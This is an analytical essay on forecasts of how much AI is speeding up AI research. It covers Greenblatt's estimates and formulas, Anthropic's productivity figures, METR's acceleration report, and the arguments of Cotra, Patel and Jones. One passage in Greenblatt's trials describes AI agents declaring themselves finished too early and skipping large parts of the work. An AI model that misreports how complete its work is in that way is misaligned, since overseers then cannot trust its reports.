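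His 2025 curve shows how the mistake could happen. Suppose that two years have passed and AI progress is 1.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, as the curve predicts. The remaining wait is 1.44 years, which already includes the current speed-up and all the later increases. Someone who divided it by 1.3 to account for the current speed-up would count that speed-up twice and wrongly conclude that only 1.1 years are left.

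Unlike an expected speed-up, one larger than the curve predicts can be a good reason to shorten the forecast, though only once. If the speed-up reaches 1.3 after one year, when the curve predicts 1.12, AIs may be a year further along than expected. The superhuman coder would then arrive after about 2.4 years instead of 3.4. But the larger speed-up could also mean that AIs have become more useful without getting closer to full automation. In that case, the curve needs a different shape and the date moves by some other amount.

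Forecasts based on trends carry a similar risk, because any measured trend already includes the help AI gave during that period. This made little difference in 2025, when AI sped up progress by 5%. If Greenblatt's five years had referred to that year's actual pace rather than the unaided pace, the wait would have been two months longer. But the error grows with the speed-up. Once AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast, five years at the observed pace equal six at the unaided pace, so a forecaster who starts the equation from five counts the existing help twice.

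The time horizons METR measures have doubled faster since 2024, which raises the same problem. Lifland and Jurkovic took the faster doubling as some evidence that longer horizons are inherently easier to double, and they also added the speed-up from AI research assistance to their model. If that assistance caused part of the faster doubling, they counted that part twice.

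## How Greenblatt's estimates changed in 2026

Greenblatt lowered his forecasts in August 2025 because that year's models had brought no large jump. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above his expectations the following winter, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again soon afterwards. One strong model would not have changed his estimate much, since some models always land above the trend. In April 2026, in his Redwood Research piece on massive software tasks, he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, nearly twice his earlier 15%.

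He had also expected AI to progress a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, because some of 2025's gains came from easy improvements to reinforcement learning and from spending more on running the AI for each task. In April he still thought these factors mattered, but he expected a substantial increase in training compute to outweigh them.

### Software tasks that AIs can check for themselves

Greenblatt was most surprised by how well AIs did on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check and which can be done with ideas already on the internet. Claude had written a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run) almost entirely by itself. He had also seen AIs do other tasks that would take people months or years, including some with no online solution to copy.

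Greenblatt attributed these results to a loop of testing and fixing. The AI first writes a set of tests, or a benchmark that scores the program. It then writes a version of the program, runs the tests and fixes what failed, and it can repeat this for as long as someone pays for the computing. The AI still makes serious mistakes and sometimes badly misunderstands the situation, but the tests usually expose the problem before it ruins the project. The tests can be wrong too, so he suggests having several AIs write them separately, or having the AI improve them as it works.

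In the earlier example of a project in five pieces, the chance of success was about 3% when nobody noticed the failures. If the AI notices every failure and can try each piece up to five times, the chance rises to about 85%. That figure is too optimistic because it treats each attempt as an independent coin toss, and some pieces will be beyond the AI however often it tries.

An AI that could always notice and repair its mistakes could finish tasks of any length. Greenblatt therefore expected each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last beyond some point. He thought AIs had already passed that point on this kind of work, somewhat sooner than he had expected. He expected the time horizon on such tasks to be years to decades at 50% success by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90% success.

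When work is easy to check, AI companies can score attempts at it during training, and the AI can check its own work as it goes. Greenblatt had not properly allowed for the second benefit, which now seemed to him the larger one. AIs did much better on tasks they could check themselves than on tasks that only the company could check during training. The difference between tasks that only the company could check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check was smaller.

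The loop works badly when a program can't be built through small fixes. Greenblatt's examples are software that runs on many machines at once and software built around difficult algorithms, where somebody has to think through the whole design. The loop also helps less when a task needs a clever idea, because repeated fixes won't produce one.

### Greenblatt's own trials

Greenblatt wrote a program to coordinate many AI agents and tried it on several kinds of work. Two of the projects were software that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He judged that the AIs did 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One result matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

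The AIs had some help from Greenblatt, who spent an hour or two writing instructions that he could partly reuse. He also had to remind them of their priorities, tell them to clean up their code, and tell them to keep working when they declared themselves finished too early. He thought that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would have helped a lot, since many of the mistakes were obvious even to someone who barely knew the project.

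He also gave the system a hard AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well. The AIs made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones deserved time. They mostly adjusted details instead of trying anything substantially different, wasted compute, and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

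The difference between months and days is large, but the comparison is rough. Greenblatt ran only a few projects, judged the results himself, and chose not to say what most of the tasks were. The research task was also unusually hard to make progress on because the easy improvements had already been made.

His attempts to automate ordinary AI safety research fell in between. The AIs could do fairly straightforward pieces of a project that would take an unaided person between a day and a few weeks. At first, Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the work, which he mostly fixed with better instructions and coordination. The remaining problem was poor judgement, as the AIs made somewhat bad choices or rated results as good when they weren't. Greenblatt often compensated by having them do the project far more thoroughly than a person would, which added a lot of low-value work. This is practical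 when experiments need little compute, but much less so when each one uses a large share of a company's chips.

### Why the gain for AI research is smaller

In Greenblatt's view, only a little AI research both requires no new ideas and costs little to check. For example, an AI can write a fast version of a new model design from an exact description and check it at small scale against a slow version known to be correct. It can also build internal tools, or try out different prompts when there is a benchmark that costs little to run. But most ways of speeding up a full training run are expensive to check, since the only real test is another such run, and some changes affect the model's quality as well as the speed of training.

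It is not very easy to tell whether a training environment is sound, and Greenblatt did not know how much harm many flawed ones would do. It therefore remains possible that AIs could bring about the much larger speed-up he had considered in 2025 by building the tasks that train their successors.

Very strong performance on easily checked tasks should therefore give a moderate speed-up, after which something else limits the company's progress. Greenblatt was not very confident of this. He thought that AIs a trillion times cheaper and faster than people at such tasks would massively accelerate AI research even if they were no better at anything else, probably by learning a lot from tiny experiments. In a less extreme case, much progress may come from dull research that needs few new ideas, which would make a very fast engineer with mediocre taste very useful. With moderately better taste, AIs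 could do months of work on a project by themselves after a human had supplied the idea.

Taste was improving substantially more slowly than AIs' general ability to carry out tasks. Greenblatt tentatively suggested that this was because taste comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the particular field. He thought that pretraining was improving perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole, and that taste learned in one field did not carry over well to others. At the current rate, AIs seemed to him at least several years away from using expensive compute as well as the best human experts. But he thought pretraining might advance unusually fast in 2026, which could reduce this obstacle.

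By the summer he was putting more weight on how much of AI research an AI can learn through training. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called AI research "pretty verifiable". Companies can have an AI train small models over and over and reward it when those models learn faster. The AI can also see when it is halfway to its goal, unlike a mathematician looking for a proof. Greenblatt expected these skills to carry over to full-scale research fairly well, "but not amazing". He thought decisions about large experiments would be the hardest part to train, because a company can run only a few such experiments.

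This is compatible with what he wrote in April, when he asked what an AI could easily check while doing the job. But by his own ranking, tasks that only the company can check during training benefit much less, so the argument he made to Patel depends heavily on skills carrying over from small experiments to large ones. He told Patel that AIs could already match people who are mediocre at machine learning research, but that being mediocre at it "is not that helpful".

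### The speed-up in early April 2026

Greenblatt estimated the current speed-up in a second April piece for Redwood Research, published just before Anthropic announced its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. He thought that AI had made engineers about 1.4 times as fast at the start of the year, and that the figure had since risen to about 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic. The rise came partly from better models and partly from improvements companies had made to the tools around them. More staff were also using AI, and people had learned to use it well and moved towards work where it helps most.

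This was faster than he had forecast. His rough curve from September 2025 starts with engineers working 1.2 times as fast and reaches about 1.4 times by April 2026. It does not reach 1.6 until four or five months later.

Greenblatt's new view of what AIs could do barely changed his estimate of how much they were speeding up AI progress overall, which was still only 1.15 or 1.2 times. His conversion formula from 2025 gives nearly the same result. If engineers are 1.6 times as fast, software progress is 1.6^0.42 = 1.22 times as fast. Overall progress is then 1.13 times as fast if software accounts for 60% of it, or 1.17 times as fast if software accounts for 80%.

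Greenblatt guessed that the speed-up was larger at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially larger at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind, whose models were worse at coding and at working as agents. He noted that DeepMind's staff might mostly be using Anthropic's models, in which case their speed-up could be much larger. A reader disputed ranking Anthropic above OpenAI, saying that OpenAI's models were better at difficult engineering and that Claude's main advantage was running for longer without stopping.

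### Anthropic's fourfold figure

Anthropic appeared to put the gain far higher in its system card for Mythos Preview. It reported a "productivity uplift" of about 4x among its staff, based on a survey, and said this was consistent with its own experience of the model. Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive...* (2026).

His first difficulty was that the figure could mean several things. It could be a labour speed-up, which would cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. It could mean that AI helped as much as quadrupling the staff would, which is a much smaller gain, because four people don't solve a problem four times as quickly as one. Or it could mean that the work people did last week would have taken them four times as long without AI. By that last measure, the engineer in the earlier example, who filled her free hours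 with charts and small tools, would report a figure of nearly five, although her labour speed-up is 1.6.

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had a labour speed-up of 4. His own guess was about 1.55 for all technical work and 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he had little confidence in either number. He also believed Anthropic employees who understood the question and had thought about it in some detail would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and METR (2026) judged that the survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk.

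The figure of 1.75 equals Greenblatt's 2025 median forecast for the end of 2026. By his estimate, engineering had reached that level about eight months early.

He said he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe that the labour speed-up was 4. His median for an *Automated Coder*, the AI Futures Project's term for an AI that can do all of a company's coding, would move from four years away to about 1.3. His median for parity in AI research would move from five years away to about 2.5.

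Almost all of this change would come from concluding that AIs were further along than he had thought, and little from faster progress from the same starting point. He doesn't show how he arrived at the 1.3 years, but his 2025 curve gives nearly the same answer. If the overall speed-up is now 1.18 and the curve is stretched so that the coder is four years away, then the coder is 1.34 years away at the point where the overall speed-up is 1.75. He thought a labour speed-up of 4 would produce that overall speed-up.

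### How much labour would double AI progress

To get from a labour speed-up of 4 to an overall speed-up of 1.75, Greenblatt used a revised formula. With L for the labour speed-up and C for the factor by which experiment compute has grown:

software speed-up S = L^0.55 × C^0.45

overall speed-up = 2/3 × S + 1/3

The two exponents add up to 1 because a company with twice the experiment compute and staff who work twice as fast should make software progress twice as fast. If AI speeds up only labour, C stays at 1. A labour speed-up of 4 then gives 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and the overall speed-up is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or a little over 1.75.

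These numbers are close to the ones Greenblatt used in September 2025, when he set the exponent on labour to 0.6 and software's share to 65%. But he called those constants somewhat charitable, and his central estimates at the time were lower. By April 2026, roughly the same constants were his best guess.

Greenblatt used the formula in a second disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the speed of overall progress. The company stated in its system card that reaching this threshold through staff productivity would take an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed. If the observed uplift is a labour speed-up of 4, the threshold would require a speed-up of 40.

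Greenblatt was very sceptical. For overall progress to double, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires a labour speed-up of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply a figure of around 8. If Anthropic's staff really were four times as fast, they would need to become only a third faster to reach 5.3.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Greenblatt thought any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 was somewhat plausible. The table shows what this range implies when software accounts for two thirds of progress.

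| Exponent on labour | Overall speed-up if L = 1.55 | If L = 4 | If L = 40 | L needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 9.2 | 3.7 |

Even with the lowest exponent, a labour speed-up of 40 more than doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic's statement would be true only if the exponent were about 0.25, which would mean extra labour adds very little without extra compute. With the highest exponent, a true labour speed-up of 4 would already have put the company past its threshold.

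Anthropic's number could be right. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30 times, and a shortage of compute could limit very large speed-ups more than the formula predicts. Software's share could also be smaller. If it were 40%, as he assumed in 2024, an exponent of 0.34 would be enough to make Anthropic right. But his later estimate of the share was well above 40%, and the share and the exponent would both have to be near the pessimistic end of the range.

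The statement makes more sense if the survey did not measure a labour speed-up. Staff keep adding work they would never have done by hand, so their answers could rise to 40 while the labour speed-up rose only to 5. Greenblatt allowed for this reading and asked Anthropic to say so if it was what the company meant. He also asked Anthropic to publish its model of how AI speeds up progress, or at least show it to outsiders, because the company seemed to be relying on a less worrying model than any public one.

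He raised a smaller objection to another argument in the system card. Anthropic reasoned that even if AI help had caused a recent acceleration in its models' capabilities, that help came from earlier models, so the acceleration did not count against Mythos. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up progress noticeably, a stronger one should speed it up more.

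### His forecasts by date

The table lists Greenblatt's forecasts from 2025 and 2026. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is another of the AI Futures Project's milestones. Greenblatt takes it to mean an AI that anyone would hire over the top human expert in any reasonably important research field, except for manual work.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Until August 2025 | Full automation by the start of 2029 | 25% |
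| | Full automation by the start of 2033 | 50% |
| August 2025 | Full automation by the start of 2029 | about 15% |
| | Full automation by the start of 2033 | 45% |
| April 2026 | Full automation by the end of 2028 | about 26% |
| | Parity by the end of 2028 | 30% |
| | Automated Coder | median around spring 2030 |
| | Parity | median early 2031 |
| | Top-expert-dominating AI | median around the second half of 2034 |
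| Summer 2026 | Full automation | around 2030 or 2031 |
| | AI that beats all humans on the job | median around 2033 |

The April update therefore did little more than reverse the earlier one, returning his probability for the end of 2028 to roughly its level before August 2025. He warned that his numbers were unstable and said he had moved somewhat towards longer timelines in the week before he published them. Cotra's median for parity, early 2030, was about a year earlier than his.

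Greenblatt's timelines seem to have shortened slightly again by the summer. In April his median for parity was early 2031, and his median for full automation must have been later because it is a stricter condition. That summer he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation around 2030 or 2031. He was speaking loosely, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

Greenblatt's medians for successive milestones are further apart than the time he expects between them. In April his medians for parity and top-expert-dominating AI were about three and a half years apart, but he thought the second would probably follow the first within about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. This is partly because each step has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up and push the later median back. He also thinks that if parity comes early, the next step will go quickly. In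 the summer interview he expected AI that beats all humans on the job within about a year of full automation, although his medians for the two were two or three years apart.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Greenblatt had moved to METR by then, but the report's citation lists only METR as author, and it is not established whether he contributed. In a response to the report, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanks him for discussion, feedback and help with modelling. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, estimates that Anthropic's labour speed-up may be around 10.

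The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt reacted on X by saying he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. By Greenblatt's April formula, AI would need to make Anthropic's staff about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace of progress by itself. That is well above the labour speed-up of 4 that he had said would bring his median date for parity forward by two and a half years.

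## The case that AI research is already speeding itself up sharply

People who think AI is already speeding up AI research sharply mostly accept the outline of Greenblatt's argument. Like him, they expect the speed-up to grow as AIs take over more of the work, and some of them use similar formulas. They disagree with him about how much of that growth has already happened.

### The AI 2027 forecasters

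In their 2025 supplement to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that software progress would run at 5 times the human pace with a superhuman coder and 25 times with an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researchers. With software accounting for 65% of AI progress, the overall speed-up would rise from 3.6 times to about 17 times.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared their *AI 2027* scenario in November 2026 with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is 1.74). That put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario, which many readers had thought too aggressive. The speed-up surprised the forecasters too, because less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive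 model-based forecast, they had put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November at under 4%. They now all expect AIs to overtake the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

On Greenblatt's 2025 curve, the overall speed-up would not reach 1.7 until about the middle of 2028. Lifland and colleagues also ran their model assuming a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for April. If both figures are right, the speed-up rose from 1.2 to 1.7 in about six months, while the same rise takes 14 months on his curve. By his April formula, the underlying labour speed-up would have risen from 1.6 to 3.7.

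### Anthropic and Jack Clark in mid-2026

Months before METR's report, people at Anthropic were already arguing that AI had begun to build itself. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, made the case from public evidence in *Import AI 455*. He thought AI could already automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering". On a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions, for example, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. When AIs fine-tuned small language models, they achieved about half the improvement that human experts had.

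Clark did not think AI could yet invent radically new ideas. Nothing more impressive had replaced "Move 37", a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo, in the ten years since, and he counted this as weak evidence against his view. But he thought the field rarely needs such ideas, because researchers mostly take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. An uncreative AI that is very good at this could still push the field forward, though more slowly than a creative one. Clark saw a more than 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

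In June, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much output with AI as without it.

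This seems to be the survey behind the fourfold figure that Greenblatt questioned in April. Favaro and Clark specified that the question covered projects staff would have worked on regardless. This answers part of his objection, since it should exclude the charts and small tools that nobody would have made by hand. Like Greenblatt, Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold.

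The more unusual evidence concerned research itself:

- **Speeding up training code.** Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4.
- **An open research problem.** Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.
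- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and had models propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

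The last result suggests that models had become useful for catching poor decisions but were still well behind researchers at their best. Favaro and Clark wrote that even if Claude never develops good research taste, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". They reasoned that setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work, so if Claude does everything else, each person can steer far more research than before.

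This argument is better evidence for a large speed-up than for a compounding one. If setting the direction takes 5% of staff time and AI does the other 95% instantly, staff work 20 times as fast, and Greenblatt's April formula gives an overall speed-up of 3.8. Better models could then increase that speed-up only by taking over some of the direction-setting. In practice the limit would be lower, because people also have to check the work. Anthropic had already found that human code review was becoming a bottleneck.

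AI use kept growing after that. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research work as of August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using around $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures measure how much work companies hand to AI, which can grow much faster than their research does.

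### Cotra's inference from METR's report

Cotra started with METR's estimate of progress and worked backward to how much faster AI must be making the staff, rather than starting with the staff's speedup and estimating its effect on progress. Anthropic had just said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. From her reading of the report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

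She first works out how much faster software progress has to be. AI help doesn't directly give the company more chips for training, so software has to provide the whole acceleration. If software accounts for a fraction s of AI progress, doubling the total requires

software speed-up S = 1 + 1/s

This is 2.5 if software accounts for two thirds of progress, and 3 if it accounts for half. Cotra considered 2.5 to 3 reasonable but used 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

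She then asks how much extra labour this takes. Her formula has the same form as Greenblatt's from April, but gives labour (L) and experiment compute (C) equal weight:

S = L^0.5 × C^0.5

If only labour has sped up, C is 1 and L is the square of S. So for software progress to be 2 to 3 times as fast, staff must work 4 to 9 times as fast.

That is the labour speed-up needed at the moment when progress doubles in speed. Sustaining the new pace takes a larger one, because researchers find the easier ideas first and each further improvement needs more work than the last. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Now Anthropic is using up ideas faster while its human workforce grows at roughly the old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to hold the pace. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up may need to be around 10 after several months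 of this.

A simple calculation shows how she could reach that result. Suppose that AI help has made Anthropic's software 1.25 times as efficient as it would otherwise be, and that the returns parameter r is 1, so that doubling efficiency takes a doubling of cumulative research effort. Each further 1% gain then takes 1.25 times as much effort. Because compute has half the weight in research effort and hasn't changed, labour has to rise by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. For software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, the labour speed-up then has to be about 10 instead of 6.25.

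The result depends heavily on how long the acceleration has lasted. If software efficiency normally grows by 0.4 powers of ten a year, as Davidson assumed in 2023, two months at 2.5 times the normal pace produce a lead of a factor of 1.25. After six months the lead is a factor of 2, and the necessary labour speed-up is 25, or 12.5 if r is 2. Cotra herself says that a speed-up substantially above or below 10 is plausible.

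Her figure also fits informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. These self-reports may be too high. In the spring, staff reported being about 4 times as productive, while Greenblatt guessed that the labour speed-up was 1.55 times. If the new reports are too high by the same ratio, the true labour speed-up is 4.6 times. Even that would make overall progress 1.9 times as fast by his April formula, if the easier ideas were still available.

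A labour speed-up of 10 is much more than having ten times the staff. Cotra compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, no matter how many.

She also thinks the speed-up could compound. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, imagines the overall speed-up rising from 2x to 4x and then 8x. But the step that raises Cotra's estimate from 4–9 to 10 counts against this extrapolation, because if Anthropic's AIs have to supply ever more labour just to keep progress at twice the old pace, they must improve even faster to reach four times the old pace.

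### The same inference with Greenblatt's constants

Greenblatt's September 2025 formula, with a software share of 65% and an exponent of 0.6 on labour, gives a somewhat smaller labour speed-up. Software progress has to be about 2.5 times as fast, which requires a labour speed-up of 2.54^(1/0.6), or 4.7. If software is again 1.25 times as efficient as it would otherwise be, the required labour speed-up rises to about 7.

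Two assumptions explain the difference from Cotra's figures. With equal weights on labour and compute, the 4.7 becomes 6.4. If software also accounts for only half of progress, it becomes 9, the top of her range. But either set of constants implies that Anthropic's staff are several times as fast as they would be without AI, far above Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 in April. To avoid her conclusion, he would have to doubt that AI had doubled the pace of progress, because going back to his own formula would not be enough.

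METR's results leave room for such doubt. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The table shows how much faster staff would have to be in each case if AI caused all of the acceleration, along with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Software accounts for 65% of progress in every case, and the figures leave out the effect of using up easier ideas.

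| Overall speed-up caused by AI | Labour speed-up, exponent 0.6 (Greenblatt, 2025) | Exponent 0.5 (Cotra) | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 22 |
| 2.9 | 9.8 | 15 | 95 |

The size of the acceleration matters more than the choice between Greenblatt's weights and Cotra's. If the acceleration is 1.1, the labour speed-up is below Greenblatt's April estimate and needs no explanation. If it is 1.4, the labour speed-up is higher than he expected but far below 10.

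METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this does not rule out experiment compute, which is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He calculates that if Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to its researchers' speedup, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. By Greenblatt's April formula, a 2.5-fold rise in both labour and experiment compute has the same effect as a 5.3-fold rise in labour alone. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

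Putting more weight on compute makes the labour speed-up that Cotra infers larger, because any given increase in staff speed then adds less to progress, and staff must therefore be faster still to double it. With an exponent of 0.3, they would have to be 22 times as fast. A reader could conclude from this that AI labour has become extremely powerful, but someone who believes that compute is the main constraint would probably find it implausible and conclude that something else caused most of Anthropic's acceleration.

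### Patel and the analogy with mathematics

A tenfold labour speed-up surprised many people because the AIs of 2026 still seem limited. Linch notes that these AIs can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot run a medium-sized internet business by themselves. He takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics than running a business.

Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view in the three months before his November essay. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AIs could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even a couple of months. He changed his mind because of METR's report, the companies' own figures, and how quickly AIs had improved at mathematics. In 2023 they could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024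 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. They reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

Patel accepts that this progress favours problems with clear goals and checkable answers. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AIs can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel draws the opposite lesson, that AIs solved a Millennium Prize problem even without those abilities.

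He thinks such narrow skill is even more useful in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and they often value a conjecture mainly for the theory people develop while trying to prove it. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Answering thousands of small, well-defined questions would therefore help these companies enormously, though it would have limited value in mathematics. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already identified its central mechanism. An AI that keeps combining known ideas might find such designs sooner.

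Two weeks later, Patel answered some readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who uses AI at work every day, saw nothing like the gains Patel had described. Patel agreed that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything. But he claims that AIs with a narrow skill at AI research will produce better learning methods, which will improve AIs in general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, for example, and it turned out to work for text and images of all kinds. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

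Cindy Wu raised a harder objection, that an AI can only improve a score once somebody has defined a good one, and that most of the work is in defining it and building the data behind it. Patel replied that AI research already has good scores. During pretraining, researchers measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and they could also test how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, also compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways of filtering text and generating it artificially, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields.

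This is a good answer to the worry that AI research has no clear goals, but it is less convincing on the computing needed to check results, where the analogy with mathematics is weakest. Checking a formal proof takes little computing, however important the theorem. Scoring a model on unseen text also takes little, but someone has to train the model first. Greenblatt's doubt about how well skills learned on small experiments carry over to large ones applies here too. Patel's own study used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing to answer one question about pretraining.

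## The case that compute and human judgement hold the gains down

People who expect the speed-up to stay small mostly accept that AIs have become very good at parts of AI research. They think the pace of research depends on the parts AIs still do badly and on how many chips a company can spare for experiments.

### The share of the work that stays human

The simplest version of the argument is Amdahl's law, which Greenblatt also relies on. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, then

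speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, with 80 spent writing code, running it and plotting the results, and 20 spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, a speed-up of 3.6. If AI does the first part instantly, the project takes 20 hours, a speed-up of 5. The speed-up cannot exceed 5 unless AI also takes over some of the other 20 hours.

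Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats Amdahl's law as one case of a broader model. In this model, research consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress is an average of the output at each. A parameter, θ, determines the type of average. At θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so very high output at one task makes up for low output at another. When θ is below zero, the tasks with the least output dominate. At θ = −1 the average is the harmonic mean, which gives Amdahl's law.

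Jones and a colleague had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Those estimates came from differences between the people on research teams, so they may not carry over to AI. But Jones points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, and economics has not sped up nearly as much.

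He calculates limits for θ = −1, assuming that a third of research spending already goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would be 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, 225 times. Progress would not be ten times as fast until AI took over about half of the human tasks, however capable it was.

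These limits are higher than Amdahl's law might suggest, because the laboratory in Jones's model moves its money to the tasks that remain. For example, a project might have ten stages, each of which takes its own team ten days. If AI makes eight stages instant, the project takes 20 days instead of 100. The eight idle teams then join the other two. If five times as many people can finish a stage five times as fast, the project takes 4 days, and the speed-up is 25 instead of 5. The table applies Jones's formula to other cases in which people do all the work at first.

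| Share of work that AI makes instant | Largest speed-up if staff stay where they are | Largest speed-up if staff move to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |

The last column is too optimistic for work that is hard to divide among people. Five teams can probably review code much faster than one, but they won't decide five times as fast which idea to pursue. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that even in conventional growth models, doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress.

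A common reply to Amdahl's law is that people change which work they do. The researcher in the first example spends 20 hours on decisions partly because a wrong guess wastes days of coding. Once coding takes none of her time, she might try five options instead of spending ten hours choosing between them. That would leave only ten hours of her own work and raise the limit on her speedup from 5 to 10. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that every published estimate of the share of knowledge work that must stay human comes from studies of how people spend their time now, and that none measures the minimum the work requires.

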